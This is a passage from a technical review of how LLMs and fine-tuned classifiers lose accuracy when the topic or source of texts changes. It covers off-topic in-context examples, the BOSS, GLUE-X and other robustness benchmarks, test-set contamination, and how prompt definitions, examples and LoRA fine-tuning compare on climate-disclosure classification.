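Roussinov and colleagues also removed parts of the detailed prompt to see which mattered. GPT-4o scored 74.4% without the explanation of what counts as topical, 72.8% without the list of genre features, and 75.2% with half of that list. By the paper's figures, these changes removed at most 44% of the improvement, although its text says more than half. The list of features apparently mattered more than the explanation of topic, but the two scores differ by only four texts.

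### Whether the gap became smaller

Roussinov and colleagues describe these gains as a reduction of the gap, by about a third for GPT-4o on genre and nearly half for Claude 3 Opus. To show this, they would also need on-topic accuracy for the new prompts, but they report it only for the basic prompt. Suppose detailed control would also raise GPT-4o's on-topic accuracy on genre by 7.2 points, from 90.4% to 97.6%. The gap would still be 21.6 points, and the prompt, though worth using, would help equally with on-topic and off-topic examples.

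There is some reason to suspect this. Roussinov and colleagues withheld the names and descriptions of the classes to test what a model learns from examples, not what it already knows about genres. The detailed genre prompt partly restores this information. Its list of features includes "giving step-by-step advice", "sharing personal experiences" and direct questions to a community, which describe the corpus's blog posts and StackExchange pages rather well. These hints should also help when the examples are on-topic.

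GPT-4o's gap on machine-written text narrowed by at least 2.8 points in this experiment. Its off-topic accuracy rose to 85.2%, so its on-topic accuracy could be at most 14.8 points higher, compared with an original gap of 17.6 points. But 85.2% is higher than the 82.8% that GPT-4o reached with on-topic examples and the basic prompt. Off-topic examples are unlikely to be better than on-topic ones, so part of the gain probably comes from a generally better prompt. No other model in the table improved enough to prove that its gap narrowed.

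Withholding the class names probably also makes the original drops larger than they would be in ordinary use, where a developer who wants to separate reviews from blog posts can tell the model so. Here the model had only the examples to learn the task from, so it had no other information to correct for a misleading set.

### The comparison with BERT

To compare the LLMs with an older method, Roussinov and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the same small sets of off-topic examples, with 200 passes over the data. BERT scored 64.4% on genre and 62.0% on machine-written text. GPT-4o with the basic prompt scored somewhat higher, at 68.8% and 65.2%, but on genre BERT matched Claude 3 Sonnet and beat GPT-3.5.

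This shows which classifier is more accurate with a few off-topic examples, but not which one loses less accuracy, because there is no on-topic score for BERT. If BERT had scored 75% with on-topic examples, its drop would be about half as large as GPT-4o's.

These results can be roughly compared with the earlier experiments on fine-tuned classifiers. Those experiments used six genres instead of two, so guessing gives about 17% accuracy rather than 50%, and drops in percentage points are not comparable. A crude correction is to count only the part of each score above chance. By this measure, GPT-4o lost 53% of its on-topic advantage over guessing on genre, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 26%, and the other four LLMs fell in between. With 30 training texts per genre, RoBERTa lost 41% and BERT 47%. These shares are only approximate, because the two experiments also differ in the number of examples and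 the measure of accuracy. Still, they give no sign that LLMs of 2023 and 2024, used in this way, were clearly more robust to a change of topic than fine-tuned classifiers.

### Correct examples that lower accuracy

Researchers already knew that the texts in the examples matter, not just the labels. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested models up to the size of GPT-3 on classification and multiple-choice tasks. Giving the examples random labels usually lowered scores by less than 5 points. Replacing the example texts with random sentences from news articles lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in three of the four set-ups. The fourth set-up, which used a model specially trained to use examples, was almost unaffected.

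The effect of changing the topic is sometimes hard to isolate in this experiment, because the news sentences also had random labels. In a task about the sentiment of financial news, one example was a description of a colour-printed lithograph with the label "neutral". Such examples do not demonstrate the task. The models are also very old now, and later work has found that labels matter more than they did in this experiment. For instance, in *Learn to Select*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reversed the labels in the examples for Qwen2.5-7B and concluded that correct labels can make a substantial difference.

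Nobody seems to have repeated the genre experiment with models released since 2024. The closest test of newer models is *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which used short film-review sentences from SST-2, with 32 examples per prompt. The researchers replaced some of the examples with versions edited to have the opposite sentiment, and changed the labels to match, so every label was still correct. For instance, a positive example that calls a film wonderful might become "I can't say this film is wonderful", with the label "negative". Each prompt stated that the task was sentiment analysis.

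Qiu and colleagues tested the models on both the original sentences and edited ones, which allows a comparison of matching and mismatched examples in both directions. The table shows average accuracy in percent over 100 random choices of examples. In the columns for edited examples, all 32 examples are edited.

| Model | Original test: no examples | Original test: original examples | Original test: edited examples | Edited test: no examples | Edited test: original examples | Edited test: edited examples |
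|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 66.0 | 93.6 | 62.6 | 85.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 81.8 | 80.8 | 95.8 |
| Gemma-4 2B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 83.2 | 52.7 | 46.1 | 28.8 |
| Gemma-4 31B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 97.3 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 84.5 | 46.1 | 93.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 91.8 | 96.7 | 99.8 |

With edited examples, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the original sentences fell from 98.9% to 66.0%, while with no examples it was 98.2%. Most of the drop occurred when few or no original examples were left. With half of the examples edited, the model still scored 96.6%. The accuracy of the largest Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 models, both from 2026, hardly changed.

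The original sentences may be too easy to test the stronger models well, since nearly all of those models score 100% without examples. On the edited sentences, which are harder, Qwen3.5-9B scored 84.5% without examples, 46.1% with original examples and 93.9% with edited ones. The original examples, though correct, thus lowered its accuracy by 38 points. Qwen3.5-27B improved with either set and scored only 3 points lower with the original examples than with the edited ones. But edited examples made Gemma-4 2B much less accurate on the edited sentences, perhaps because it could not identify what the examples had in common.

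Qiu and colleagues also checked whether any unusual example would lower accuracy as much. They replaced the example sentences with neutral statements of fact, such as "The sun rises in the east", and Llama-3.1-8B still scored 95.1% on the original sentences. They argue that an LLM uses the examples to guess both the task and the kind of text that will come next. If the examples contain a lot of negated praise, a small model may start to treat praise as a sign of a negative review. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment does not test it directly.

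The edited examples are a much harsher test than an ordinary change of topic, because they come from AdvGLUE, a collection of sentences meant to fool classifiers, and their wording stays very close to the originals. They did less harm when Qiu and colleagues made them less similar to the originals. The test set is also small. It probably has about 110 sentences, since every score without examples is a multiple of 1/110, and the 100 repetitions vary only the examples. The models also had to answer with a single token, so they could not reason about the examples first. The results show that correct examples can do harm even when the prompt names the task, and that the largest models were harmed much less, but they don't establish how much accuracy a 2026 model would lose from examples about another topic.

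### Similar examples, unrelated examples and none

Examples can lower a model's score even when they come from the same source as the test texts. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, 2026) classified political texts with Mistral-7B and Llama-3.3-70B, drawing all their examples from the training data of the same dataset. Random examples lowered the F1 score in all 12 comparisons. Choosing the examples most similar to each test text usually raised it, for instance from 0.55 to 0.77 for Mistral-7B on reports of political violence in Pakistan.

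Mishra and colleagues also tried a simple vote, which gives each text the most common label among its retrieved examples and uses no LLM. On two of the three datasets, the vote achieved 74% to 93% of Mistral-7B's improvement. The improvement therefore does not mean that the model had learned the task better from similar examples. Similar texts often have the same label, so the examples largely revealed the answer. That cannot explain the gap in the genre experiment if each prompt contained equal numbers of examples from both genres.

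The benefit of similar examples also varies widely between tasks. Jiang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B either random examples or the most similar ones from the same dataset. Using similar examples raised accuracy from 74.0% to 92.5% in separating subjective from objective sentences, but only from 95.2% to 96.1% on film reviews. Similar examples can add little when a model already does well without them.

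More examples do not necessarily make up for a poor match. *LAMUS* (2026), a study of arguments in US court decisions, reports that Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 67.2% with no examples to 53.9% with 100. The examples were general legal scenarios, while the test texts came from Texas criminal courts, and the study attributes the drop to this mismatch. That explanation is plausible but unproven, because the study did not test the model with 100 examples from Texas. A small model may also perform poorly with such a long prompt.

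Some models gain little from examples of any kind. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) found that Llama 4 Scout was most accurate with no examples and became less accurate as more were added. Gemini and GPT-4o-mini already had F1 scores above 0.84 without examples, and adding them improved the scores only slightly and unreliably. Llama 3.1 8B did need examples, but mainly to learn the required answer format, and examples from another topic would presumably work just as well for that.

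## Benchmarks that test one trained model on many datasets

Multi-dataset benchmarks are closer to practice than experiments that change only the topic, because more than the topic changes when a developer moves to a new source. Researchers fine-tune a model on one large dataset per task, test it unchanged on datasets from other sources, and give an LLM the same test texts. *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced such a benchmark, called BOSS, with four datasets for each of five tasks. Three of the tasks are text classification: sentiment analysis, toxicity detection and natural language inference. The other two are finding names in a text and finding answers in a text.

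### How BOSS chose its datasets

For each task, Yuan and colleagues picked a large and varied training set. They then looked for test sets that came from other sources, had little similarity to the training set and caused a fine-tuned model to lose a lot of accuracy. They measured similarity with SimCSE, a model that turns texts into vectors, on a scale where 100 means identical.

For toxicity detection, Yuan and colleagues trained on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments far larger than the other candidates. They ruled out two datasets as too similar to it, with similarity scores of 79.6 and 76.2. Two others both consisted of tweets, so they kept only Implicit Hate, where the hostility is often indirect and harder to recognise. They also dropped a set of posts from the Stormfront forum because a fine-tuned T5-large still classified 80.4% of them correctly. That left three datasets: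 Implicit Hate; ToxiGen, which is machine-written; and AdvCivil, which they made by adding typos and distracting sentences to existing texts. They kept AdvCivil despite its similarity score of 95.2 because the similarity resulted from how they had built it.

For natural language inference, the training set is MNLI, a collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs from ten genres of written and spoken English. The test sets are ANLI, ContractNLI (legal contracts) and WANLI, which people and a language model wrote together. WANLI was also included as an exception. Its similarity to MNLI is 85.2, higher than that of two datasets that were excluded for being similar, but it is based on MNLI.

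The sentiment classifier was trained on 30,000 Amazon reviews, with one star labelled negative, three neutral and five positive. Its test sets are the film-review collection SST, the SemEval collection of tweets and DynaSent. Some of the chosen sets are hard by design. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes DynaSent as examples gathered by adversarial methods to mislead models trained on standard sentiment data. ANLI was likewise collected in rounds, each intended to fool existing models.

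### Fine-tuned T5 and GPT-3.5

The table shows accuracy in percent. The two fine-tuned models were trained on the first dataset in each task. The two OpenAI models, both from the GPT-3.5 generation, were given no examples.

| Test set | Fine-tuned T5-large | Fine-tuned T5-3B | text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sentiment** | | | | |
| Amazon | 90.9 | 90.6 | 82.9 | 85.6 |
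| DynaSent | 47.4 | 51.1 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| SemEval | 49.9 | 50.9 | 66.9 | 68.3 |
| SST | 75.2 | 74.1 | 77.1 | 77.0 |
| **Toxicity** | | | | |
| Civil Comments | 87.2 | 86.3 | 74.2 | 76.1 |
| AdvCivil | 57.5 | 60.8 | 69.1 | 80.6 |
| Implicit Hate | 63.8 | 63.1 | 60.6 | 52.7 |
| ToxiGen | 68.8 | 70.6 | 69.0 | 72.8 |
| **Inference** | | | | |
| MNLI | 89.4 | 90.6 | 69.7 | 68.8 |
| ANLI | 36.2 | 46.0 | 48.4 | 46.8 |
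| ContractNLI | 37.1 | 44.6 | 37.4 | 50.8 |
| WANLI | 63.3 | 65.2 | 52.2 | 49.0 |

The paper is inconsistent about which T5 model the first column reports. Its text mentions the smaller T5-base, but the toxicity and inference scores also appear in its tables for T5-large. Another table gives somewhat different toxicity scores for the fine-tuned model, such as 50.7% on AdvCivil, but the differences don't change whether T5 or GPT-3.5 Turbo scores higher on any of the four sets.

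GPT-3.5 Turbo has its clearest advantage in sentiment analysis. It was 5 points behind T5-large on Amazon reviews but 27 points ahead on DynaSent, 18 on SemEval and only 2 on SST. Fine-tuning a larger model, T5-3B, made little difference. It did about as well as T5-large on SemEval and SST and 4 points better on DynaSent.

Some of T5's errors may come from a change in what the label "neutral" means. A three-star review often mixes praise with complaints, while a neutral tweet may just state a fact. T5 learned the first meaning from the Amazon reviews it was fine-tuned on, whereas GPT-3.5 can use the ordinary one.

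The inference results are mixed. GPT-3.5 Turbo beat T5-large by 11 points on ANLI, where T5-large was barely better than guessing among three classes, but trailed it by 14 points on WANLI. ContractNLI is an extreme change of source from MNLI, with an average premise nearly 90 times as long. Two weak models without fine-tuning both scored exactly 46.29% on ContractNLI, probably by giving the same answer every time. If so, T5-large did worse than a constant answer, and GPT-3.5 Turbo beat a constant answer by less than 5 points.

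Not every LLM of 2023 had this advantage. Without examples, LLaMA-7B scored 37.6% on SemEval and 46.4% on SST, lower than the fine-tuned T5-large on both.

### What the toxicity scores can show

The toxicity scores are harder to interpret because the test sets seem to contain very different proportions of toxic texts. The evidence comes from two weak models. T0-3B scored 10.6% on Civil Comments and 80.9% on AdvCivil, while LLaMA-7B with examples scored 89.7% and 20.2%. Their scores add up to between 100% and 104% on all four toxicity sets, as would be expected if T0-3B nearly always answered "toxic" and LLaMA-7B nearly always answered "benign". If so, about 10% of the Civil Comments test set is toxic, compared with about 80% of AdvCivil.

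A program that always answered "benign" would therefore score about 90% on Civil Comments, more than the fine-tuned T5-large, and one that always answered "toxic" would match GPT-3.5 Turbo's 80.6% on AdvCivil.

T5-large's fall from 87.2% to 57.5% doesn't even require a change in its behaviour. Suppose it catches 49% of toxic texts and correctly passes 91.4% of benign ones in both sets. Its expected accuracy is then

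0.10 × 0.49 + 0.90 × 0.914 = 0.872

on Civil Comments and

0.80 × 0.49 + 0.20 × 0.914 = 0.575

on AdvCivil. GPT-3.5 Turbo's two scores fit a model that catches about 82% of toxic texts and passes about 75% of benign ones. The typos and distracting sentences in AdvCivil probably did lower T5's recall, but accuracy alone cannot separate this from the change in class proportions. GPT-3.5 Turbo may just have been quicker to call a text toxic.

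### How the scores on old and new sources move together

Yuan and colleagues also tested whether models that score higher on the training source score higher on other sources. They trained many versions of each model, varying its size and the number of training examples, training steps and adjustable weights. They then plotted the two accuracies against each other and found three patterns.

In sentiment analysis, both scores rose together roughly linearly. The slope was steeper for T5-base and T5-large, whose accuracy on Amazon reviews was above about 85%, than for T5-small. The scores for toxicity detection on Implicit Hate and ToxiGen also followed a rising line.

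In extractive question answering, as the score on the training source increased, the score on the new source rose slowly at first and much faster after a turning point. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models first learn the shortcuts of the training source and later learn the task more generally, so the last few points gained on the training source bring large improvements on other sources.

In natural language inference, the relation was V-shaped, with accuracy on the new sets first falling and then recovering as accuracy on MNLI rose. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to a "distractor task", such as checking how many words the two sentences share. In their account, a model of moderate ability gets better at this easier task, which raises its accuracy on MNLI but lowers it on the new sets, while a stronger model stops relying on it. This is plausible, but the plots do not show what the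 models were using. The pattern also limits the use of effective robustness, which depends on a single rising curve to predict the new score from the old one.

AdvCivil fitted none of these patterns, because models that did better on Civil Comments did worse on it. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to a growing reliance on shortcuts that the altered texts no longer contain. A simpler possible explanation is that the two datasets have different class proportions. As a model labels more texts benign, its accuracy rises on Civil Comments, where 90% of texts are benign, and falls on AdvCivil, where 80% are toxic.

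*GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a larger benchmark, found a linear relation in most cases. It kept the training data of GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks, and added 15 test sets from other sources for eight tasks. It did not select these sets by how badly a model did on them, but the average score of the 19 fine-tuned models in the main comparison still fell by about 20% of its original value. The best model, ELECTRA-large, fell from 89.2 to 74.6. Human annotators, who had seen instructions and a few examples from the original source, scored 80.1 on the new sets, only 5.5 points above ELECTRA-large. Much of ELECTRA-large's 14.6-point drop may therefore reflect difficult texts or inconsistent labels. Model size was a poor guide to robustness. GPT2-large has more than twice as many parameters as ELECTRA-large but scored 8 points lower on the new sets.

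### Five training methods that hardly help

Several training methods are supposed to make a classifier more robust without any texts from the new source. Yuan and colleagues tested five on BOSS:

- EDA replaces, inserts, swaps or deletes words at random to create additional training texts.
- FreeLB makes small changes to the vectors that represent the words, chosen to make the text as hard as possible to classify, and trains the model to give the right answer anyway.
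- Focal loss gives more weight to texts that the model finds difficult.
- Label smoothing trains the model to be slightly less than certain of each label.
- The ensemble method combines the main model with one that captures shortcuts, so that the main model has less reason to learn them.

Ordinary fine-tuning averaged 55.5% on the nine new classification test sets. FreeLB averaged 56.3%, focal loss 55.5%, label smoothing 55.2%, EDA 54.2% and the ensemble method 44.9%. FreeLB's small lead came entirely from gains of 6 points on AdvCivil and 4 on ContractNLI, two sets where accuracy is a doubtful measure. Its average on the other seven was slightly lower than that of ordinary fine-tuning.

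EDA was especially harmful in natural language inference, where it cut accuracy on MNLI itself from 89.4% to 65.6%. Deleting one word can change whether one sentence follows from another, so many of the altered pairs may have had the wrong label. EDA raised accuracy on ContractNLI by 9 points to 46.25%, but that is almost exactly what a model would probably score by giving the same answer every time. Its toxicity scores match those of ordinary fine-tuning to two decimal places on all four datasets, which looks like a copying error.

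One likely reason for these weak results is that all five methods work from the original training texts. They can reduce a model's reliance on a few words, but they cannot supply the vocabulary of tweets or another team's definition of "neutral". In the genre experiments, by contrast, synthetic texts helped only when their topics came from unlabelled target texts.

### Examples from the training set and from the test source

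Yuan and colleagues also gave the LLMs in-context examples, either from the fine-tuned model's training set or from the training portion of the test source. The difference between the two results is a target drop. The table covers the six classification datasets for which both kinds of examples were possible.

| Test set | GPT-3.5 Turbo: no examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo: training set | GPT-3.5 Turbo: test source | text-davinci-003: no examples | text-davinci-003: training set | text-davinci-003: test source |
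|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynaSent | 74.5 | 77.2 | 79.1 | 70.1 | 74.9 | 75.7 |
| SemEval | 68.3 | 65.3 | 66.8 | 66.9 | 68.9 | 65.1 |
| SST | 77.0 | 75.1 | 75.0 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 74.0 |
| ToxiGen | 72.8 | 76.1 | 73.9 | 69.0 | 77.0 | 75.3 |
| ANLI | 46.8 | 49.5 | 49.7 | 48.4 | 50.9 | 49.9 |
| WANLI | 49.0 | 49.5 | 49.5 | 52.2 | 53.3 | 53.1 |
| Average | 64.7 | 65.4 | 65.7 | 64.0 | 67.0 | 65.5 |

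For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the source of the examples made almost no difference on average. Text-davinci-003 scored 1.5 points higher with examples from the training set than with examples from the test source, so the target drop was negative. Yuan and colleagues conclude that examples from the training set are generally more effective. That seems too strong, because these differences are small and LLaMA-7B scored 5 points higher on SemEval with examples from SemEval than with examples from the training set.

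Different prompts may explain why this result seems to conflict with the genre experiments, where off-topic examples lowered accuracy by 9 to 22 points. In those experiments the classes had no names, so the models had to work out the task from the examples. The BOSS prompts included a description of the task, so the models had much less to learn from the examples. The examples from the test source may also have been poor. A pair from ANLI that an annotator wrote to fool a model is a confusing illustration of what "contradiction" means, whereas an ordinary pair from MNLI is probably a clear one.

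Examples can lower a model's score even when they come from the same source as the test set. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on Civil Comments fell from 76.1% to 60.2% when it was given examples from that dataset. If about half of the examples were toxic, as in a balanced training set, they could have led the model to predict far more toxic comments than the test set contained.

### Results when every domain is both source and target

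In BOSS, the fine-tuned model is always trained on the same dataset, so the benchmark measures the source drop but not the target drop. Calderon and colleagues avoided this limitation by training and testing on every domain within a task. They also chose domains, such as product categories or subjects of Wikipedia articles, that mostly differ in topic and share a labelling scheme. Their study covers more than 14,000 domain shifts, with 12 fine-tuned models and nine LLMs given examples in the prompt.

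The table compares the best fine-tuned model for each task with GPT-4, which received four examples. Both were tested on the same three domains per task. Scores are F1 for the first four tasks and similarity to a reference text for the other three, which involve writing text.

| Task | Fine-tuned, same domain | Fine-tuned, new domain | GPT-4, same domain | GPT-4, new domain | Worst target drop, fine-tuned | Worst target drop, GPT-4 |
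|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 95.5 | 91.7 | 95.2 | 94.7 | 10.2 | 2.0 |
| Natural language inference | 91.0 | 89.0 | 87.0 | 86.0 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| Aspect-based sentiment analysis | 74.4 | 47.2 | 51.0 | 47.9 | 32.4 | 6.9 |
| Question answering | 83.7 | 83.5 | 71.0 | 71.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Question writing | 77.7 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 75.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Summarization | 63.2 | 62.0 | 64.1 | 64.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
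| Title writing | 65.1 | 63.2 | 58.0 | 57.9 | 5.1 | 0.4 |

Within a domain, fine-tuned models led in six of the seven tasks. When the domain changed, they led in four, and GPT-4 led in sentiment analysis, aspect-based sentiment analysis and summarization. Calderon and colleagues' statement that LLMs "often" surpass fine-tuned models across domains is therefore fair. They also write that fine-tuned models beat every LLM outside the GPT family in both settings, but in their sentiment analysis results, Llama 2 70B scored 93.9 on new domains, 2 points above the best fine-tuned model.

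Most average losses were small, even for fine-tuned models. The main exception was aspect-based sentiment analysis, where a model labels individual words, for instance to pick out the product features a reviewer mentions. These features differ completely between laptops and restaurants, and the fine-tuned model lost 27 points. GPT-4 lost only 3 points, but its initial score was 51.0, so its stability was of limited use.

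Over all six sentiment domains, RoBERTa-large lost 3.0 points on average, but its worst pair had a target drop of 19.8 points. Larger fine-tuned models usually lost less, and in the classification tasks, models with more training data usually did too. For LLMs, additional examples generally raised scores on both familiar and new domains, but sometimes slightly widened the gap between them. Choosing the source examples most similar to each test text did not help. Sometimes all the chosen examples had the same label, and the LLM then tended to repeat it.

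Many of the largest source drops came from a move to a harder domain. In aspect-based sentiment analysis, GPT-3.5's worst source drop was 37.0 points, but its worst target drop was 2.4, so using examples from the target domain instead would have barely improved its score. Across the fine-tuned models, the difference in difficulty between domains (SS − TT) accounted for 83% of the variation in the source drop for natural language inference, but only 34% for sentiment analysis. These percentages partly reflect the fact that the source drop includes SS − TT by definition, but they do show that in natural language inference the training domain had a small effect compared with differences in difficulty.

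### Test sets chosen because fine-tuned models fail on them

Calderon and colleagues count BOSS among the studies that use especially hard test sets and so make the problem look worse than it usually is. The way BOSS selects its test sets also favours LLMs in the comparison. Suppose classifier A scores 80, 75, 72, 68, 65 and 60 on six datasets, and classifier B scores 66, 74, 69, 71, 73 and 67 on the same six. Both average 70. If a researcher keeps only the three datasets on which A did worst, A averages 64.3 and B averages 70.3, a 6-point difference that comes entirely from the selection.

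The choice of datasets in BOSS could tilt its results considerably. T5-large averaged 63.4% on the three toxicity sets that Yuan and colleagues kept and 79.0% on the four they left out. In natural language inference, the averages were 45.5% and 76.0%, although two of the excluded sets have only two classes, which makes them easier. No LLM scores are available for the excluded sets. The people who collected DynaSent and ANLI were also trying to mislead models of an earlier generation, not GPT-3.5.

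Yuan and colleagues' exclusion of easy test sets is defensible, because such sets cannot show which classifier is better. On SNLI, one of the excluded sets, T5-large scored only 2 points lower than on MNLI. A developer may also care more about the sources on which a classifier fails than about the average source. The selection did not guarantee that the LLMs would do better, since GPT-3.5 Turbo was less accurate than T5-large on WANLI and Implicit Hate.

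Its 27-point lead on DynaSent is probably too large for selection alone to explain. However, the domains that Calderon and colleagues used are more ordinary and give a better idea of the usual advantage in sentiment analysis, which was 3 points for GPT-4. That figure may be too low for a developer whose new source uses different labelling rules, because the rules mostly stay the same across those domains.

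Results also depend on the mix of items in a benchmark, even when nobody chose that mix to be hard for a particular model. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, gave different weights to the items in four well-known benchmarks, including ANLI. Scores shifted by up to 10%, and models moved by up to five places in a ranking of 14.

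In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested whether success on one new dataset predicts success on another. They fine-tuned two families of open models, OPT and OLMo2, on 128 examples from MNLI or SNLI, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. They then tested each model on seven other inference datasets, all with two classes. After training on SNLI, the largest OPT model beat the largest OLMo2 model 76.8% to 60.7% on SciTail, a set of science questions. On PAWS, a set of sentence pairs with almost the same words, the OLMo2 model won 69.6% to 49.7%. If a benchmark had included only one of these two sets, the model that ranked higher would have depended on which set it was.

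Boglioni and colleagues also tested models at several points during training. At each point, they predicted a model's accuracy on each new dataset from its accuracy on the training source, and recorded how far the real accuracy was above or below the prediction. The correlation between these differences was positive for some pairs of new datasets and negative for others, and the same pair could change sign from one model to another. If robustness were a single general ability, the correlations should usually be positive. The experiment covers only natural language inference, but it is a good reason not to generalise from three test sets per task.

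GPT-3.5 is also far larger than T5, so the comparison in BOSS does not separate the effect of the training method from that of model size. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) compared fine-tuning and in-context examples using the same models, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and the same number of examples. The two approaches generalised about equally well. The advantage of GPT-3.5 over T5 is therefore weak evidence that prompting itself is more robust than fine-tuning, though it still matters to a developer choosing between the two models.

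### Test sets that an LLM may have seen

Most of these test sets were public before the LLMs were trained. If an LLM has seen DynaSent or SST with its labels, the test is no longer out-of-distribution for it, and its score partly measures memory. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the only confirmed difference between an LLM's training data and a test set is time, when the test texts appeared after the training data ended.

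*Task Contamination* (2023) compared 12 models on 16 datasets, some released before the models' training data was collected and some after. On the newer datasets, and where the researchers could not get a model to reproduce training examples for the task, the models rarely did significantly better than always giving the most common answer. This suggests that earlier results obtained without examples in the prompt depended heavily on the models having seen the tasks in training. But these models date from 2023 or earlier, and the newer datasets may be harder. The survey *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) cites a second study in which OpenAI models did better on older benchmarks, and reports that the pattern persists after allowing for difficulty. It also reports that models do not necessarily do worse on more recent code-writing tests.

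GPT-3.5 Turbo scored only 47% on ANLI and 77% on SST, so it cannot have memorised the BOSS test sets completely. Partial exposure is harder to exclude. Boglioni and colleagues applied two detection methods to their open models, and most results were inconclusive. AdvCivil was the only new classification set in BOSS, but Yuan and colleagues derived it from public comments. Its class proportions also make the LLM's high score hard to interpret.

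Exposure affects the comparisons by Calderon and colleagues differently. Their target drop compares an LLM with itself on the same test texts, so exposure would inflate both scores. Subtracting one from the other removes some of the bias but not all of it, because a model trained on the answers depends less on good examples and will seem more robust to bad ones. The comparison of GPT-4 with a fine-tuned model does not cancel the bias in this way. Current LLMs are several generations newer and would probably do better on BOSS, but its test sets have been public for years, so a higher score would be even harder to interpret.

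Texts written after a model's training would be a cleaner test. The closest large experiment concerns chatbots rather than classifiers. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models on real requests to OpenAI's models from one period, group of users or place. They compared each model with a copy trained on requests like those in the test, which resembles measuring a target drop. GPT-4o judged which answer was better. On requests from month 7, a Qwen2.5-7B model trained on requests up to month 3 lost 53% of comparisons and tied 15% against a copy whose training data extended to month 7.

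The average loss rate was 73% over all 192 combinations and 88% between groups of users. These rates measure how often a copy lost a comparison, not how much worse its answers were, so a copy that is only slightly better can win most of the time. The requests date from April 2023 to May 2024, so the original Qwen and Llama models may have been trained on similar ones. The experiment still shows that fine-tuning an LLM on one group's texts can leave it at a disadvantage with another's, even when the underlying model was trained on a large part of the web.

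## Definitions, examples and fine-tuning compared when the document source changes

A developer with labelled texts from one source can adapt an LLM to a task by defining the classes in the prompt, adding a few of the labelled texts as examples, or fine-tuning the model on all of them. The method that works best on that source may not work best on a new one. Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *What Transfers Under Source Shift?*, tested this on company statements about climate change, using two collections with the same labels but different kinds of document.

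### Report passages and sample disclosures

The four labels are Governance, Strategy, Risk Management, and Metrics & Targets. They come from the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), which recommended what companies should publish about climate risks. The first collection has 1,320 passages from companies' annual and sustainability reports. Li and colleagues set aside 320 of them for testing and used the other 1,000 for examples and fine-tuning. The second collection has 593 disclosures that the TCFD had listed as examples for companies. The main experiment used them only for testing.

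The sample disclosures are much shorter than the report passages, with a median of 151 characters against 436. One report passage labelled Strategy describes wildfires in California over several sentences, while a sample disclosure with the same label says in one sentence that damage from floods and drought will probably increase. Terms from the TCFD framework are about twice as frequent in the sample disclosures. The largest class in the report passages is Strategy, with 61.6%, while the largest in the sample disclosures is Risk Management, with 30.5%.

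A simple classifier guessed which collection a text came from with 81.2% accuracy, which corresponds to a proxy A-distance of about 1.25 out of a maximum of 2. This may overstate the distance, because always guessing "report" would be right 69% of the time in the full collections, and the different class proportions also make guessing easier.

Li and colleagues prompted eleven LLMs released between May 2024 and February 2026, including GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini and several Llama and Qwen models. They also fine-tuned four of the open models with LoRA. All in-context examples and fine-tuning data came from the reports.

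### Gains on the old and the new source

The table shows how many points of macro-F1 (on a scale from 0 to 100) each method added to its own baseline. The LoRA figures are averages over four models and the others over eleven.

| Method | Baseline | Gain on report passages | Gain on sample disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed definitions | Label names only | +3.2 | +5.8 |
| Eight random examples | Short definitions, no examples | +2.9 | +2.3 |
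| Examples with similar words | Short definitions, no examples | +8.0 | +0.5 |
| Examples with similar meaning | Short definitions, no examples | +7.9 | +1.0 |
| LoRA with short definitions | Same prompt, no fine-tuning | +14.1 | +3.7 |

Choosing similar examples helped a lot on report passages but hardly at all on sample disclosures. When the examples were chosen for similar wording, four of the eleven models did worse on the sample disclosures than with no examples. Part of the 8-point gain on reports comes from using the number of examples that gave each model its best score on those reports. With the same settings for every model, the gain was 5.3 to 6.9 points.

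The gains in the table are not directly comparable because the baselines differ. The gain from detailed definitions is measured against a prompt with only label names, while the gains from the other methods are measured against a prompt with short definitions. Compared with short definitions, detailed definitions and random examples each added 2.3 points on the sample disclosures, reaching 66.6. On the reports, detailed definitions brought no gain over short ones.

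A plain source drop would be misleading here because the sample disclosures are probably easier to classify than the reports. They are short and to the point, and their more even class proportions may also raise macro-F1. With short definitions and no examples, all eleven models scored higher on the sample disclosures, averaging 64.3 compared with 58.5 on the reports. With random examples from the reports, the average was 61.4 on report passages and 66.6 on sample disclosures, a source drop of −5.2 points.

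### How much detail to put in a definition

Li and colleagues tried four levels of definition, each adding text to the previous one. These are the average scores without examples.

| Content of the prompt | Report passages | Sample disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Label names | 55.3 | 60.8 |
| Plus a short official description of each class | 58.5 | 64.3 |
| Plus 11 recommended disclosures | 58.5 | 66.6 |
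| Plus 27 detailed criteria | 55.4 | 66.4 |

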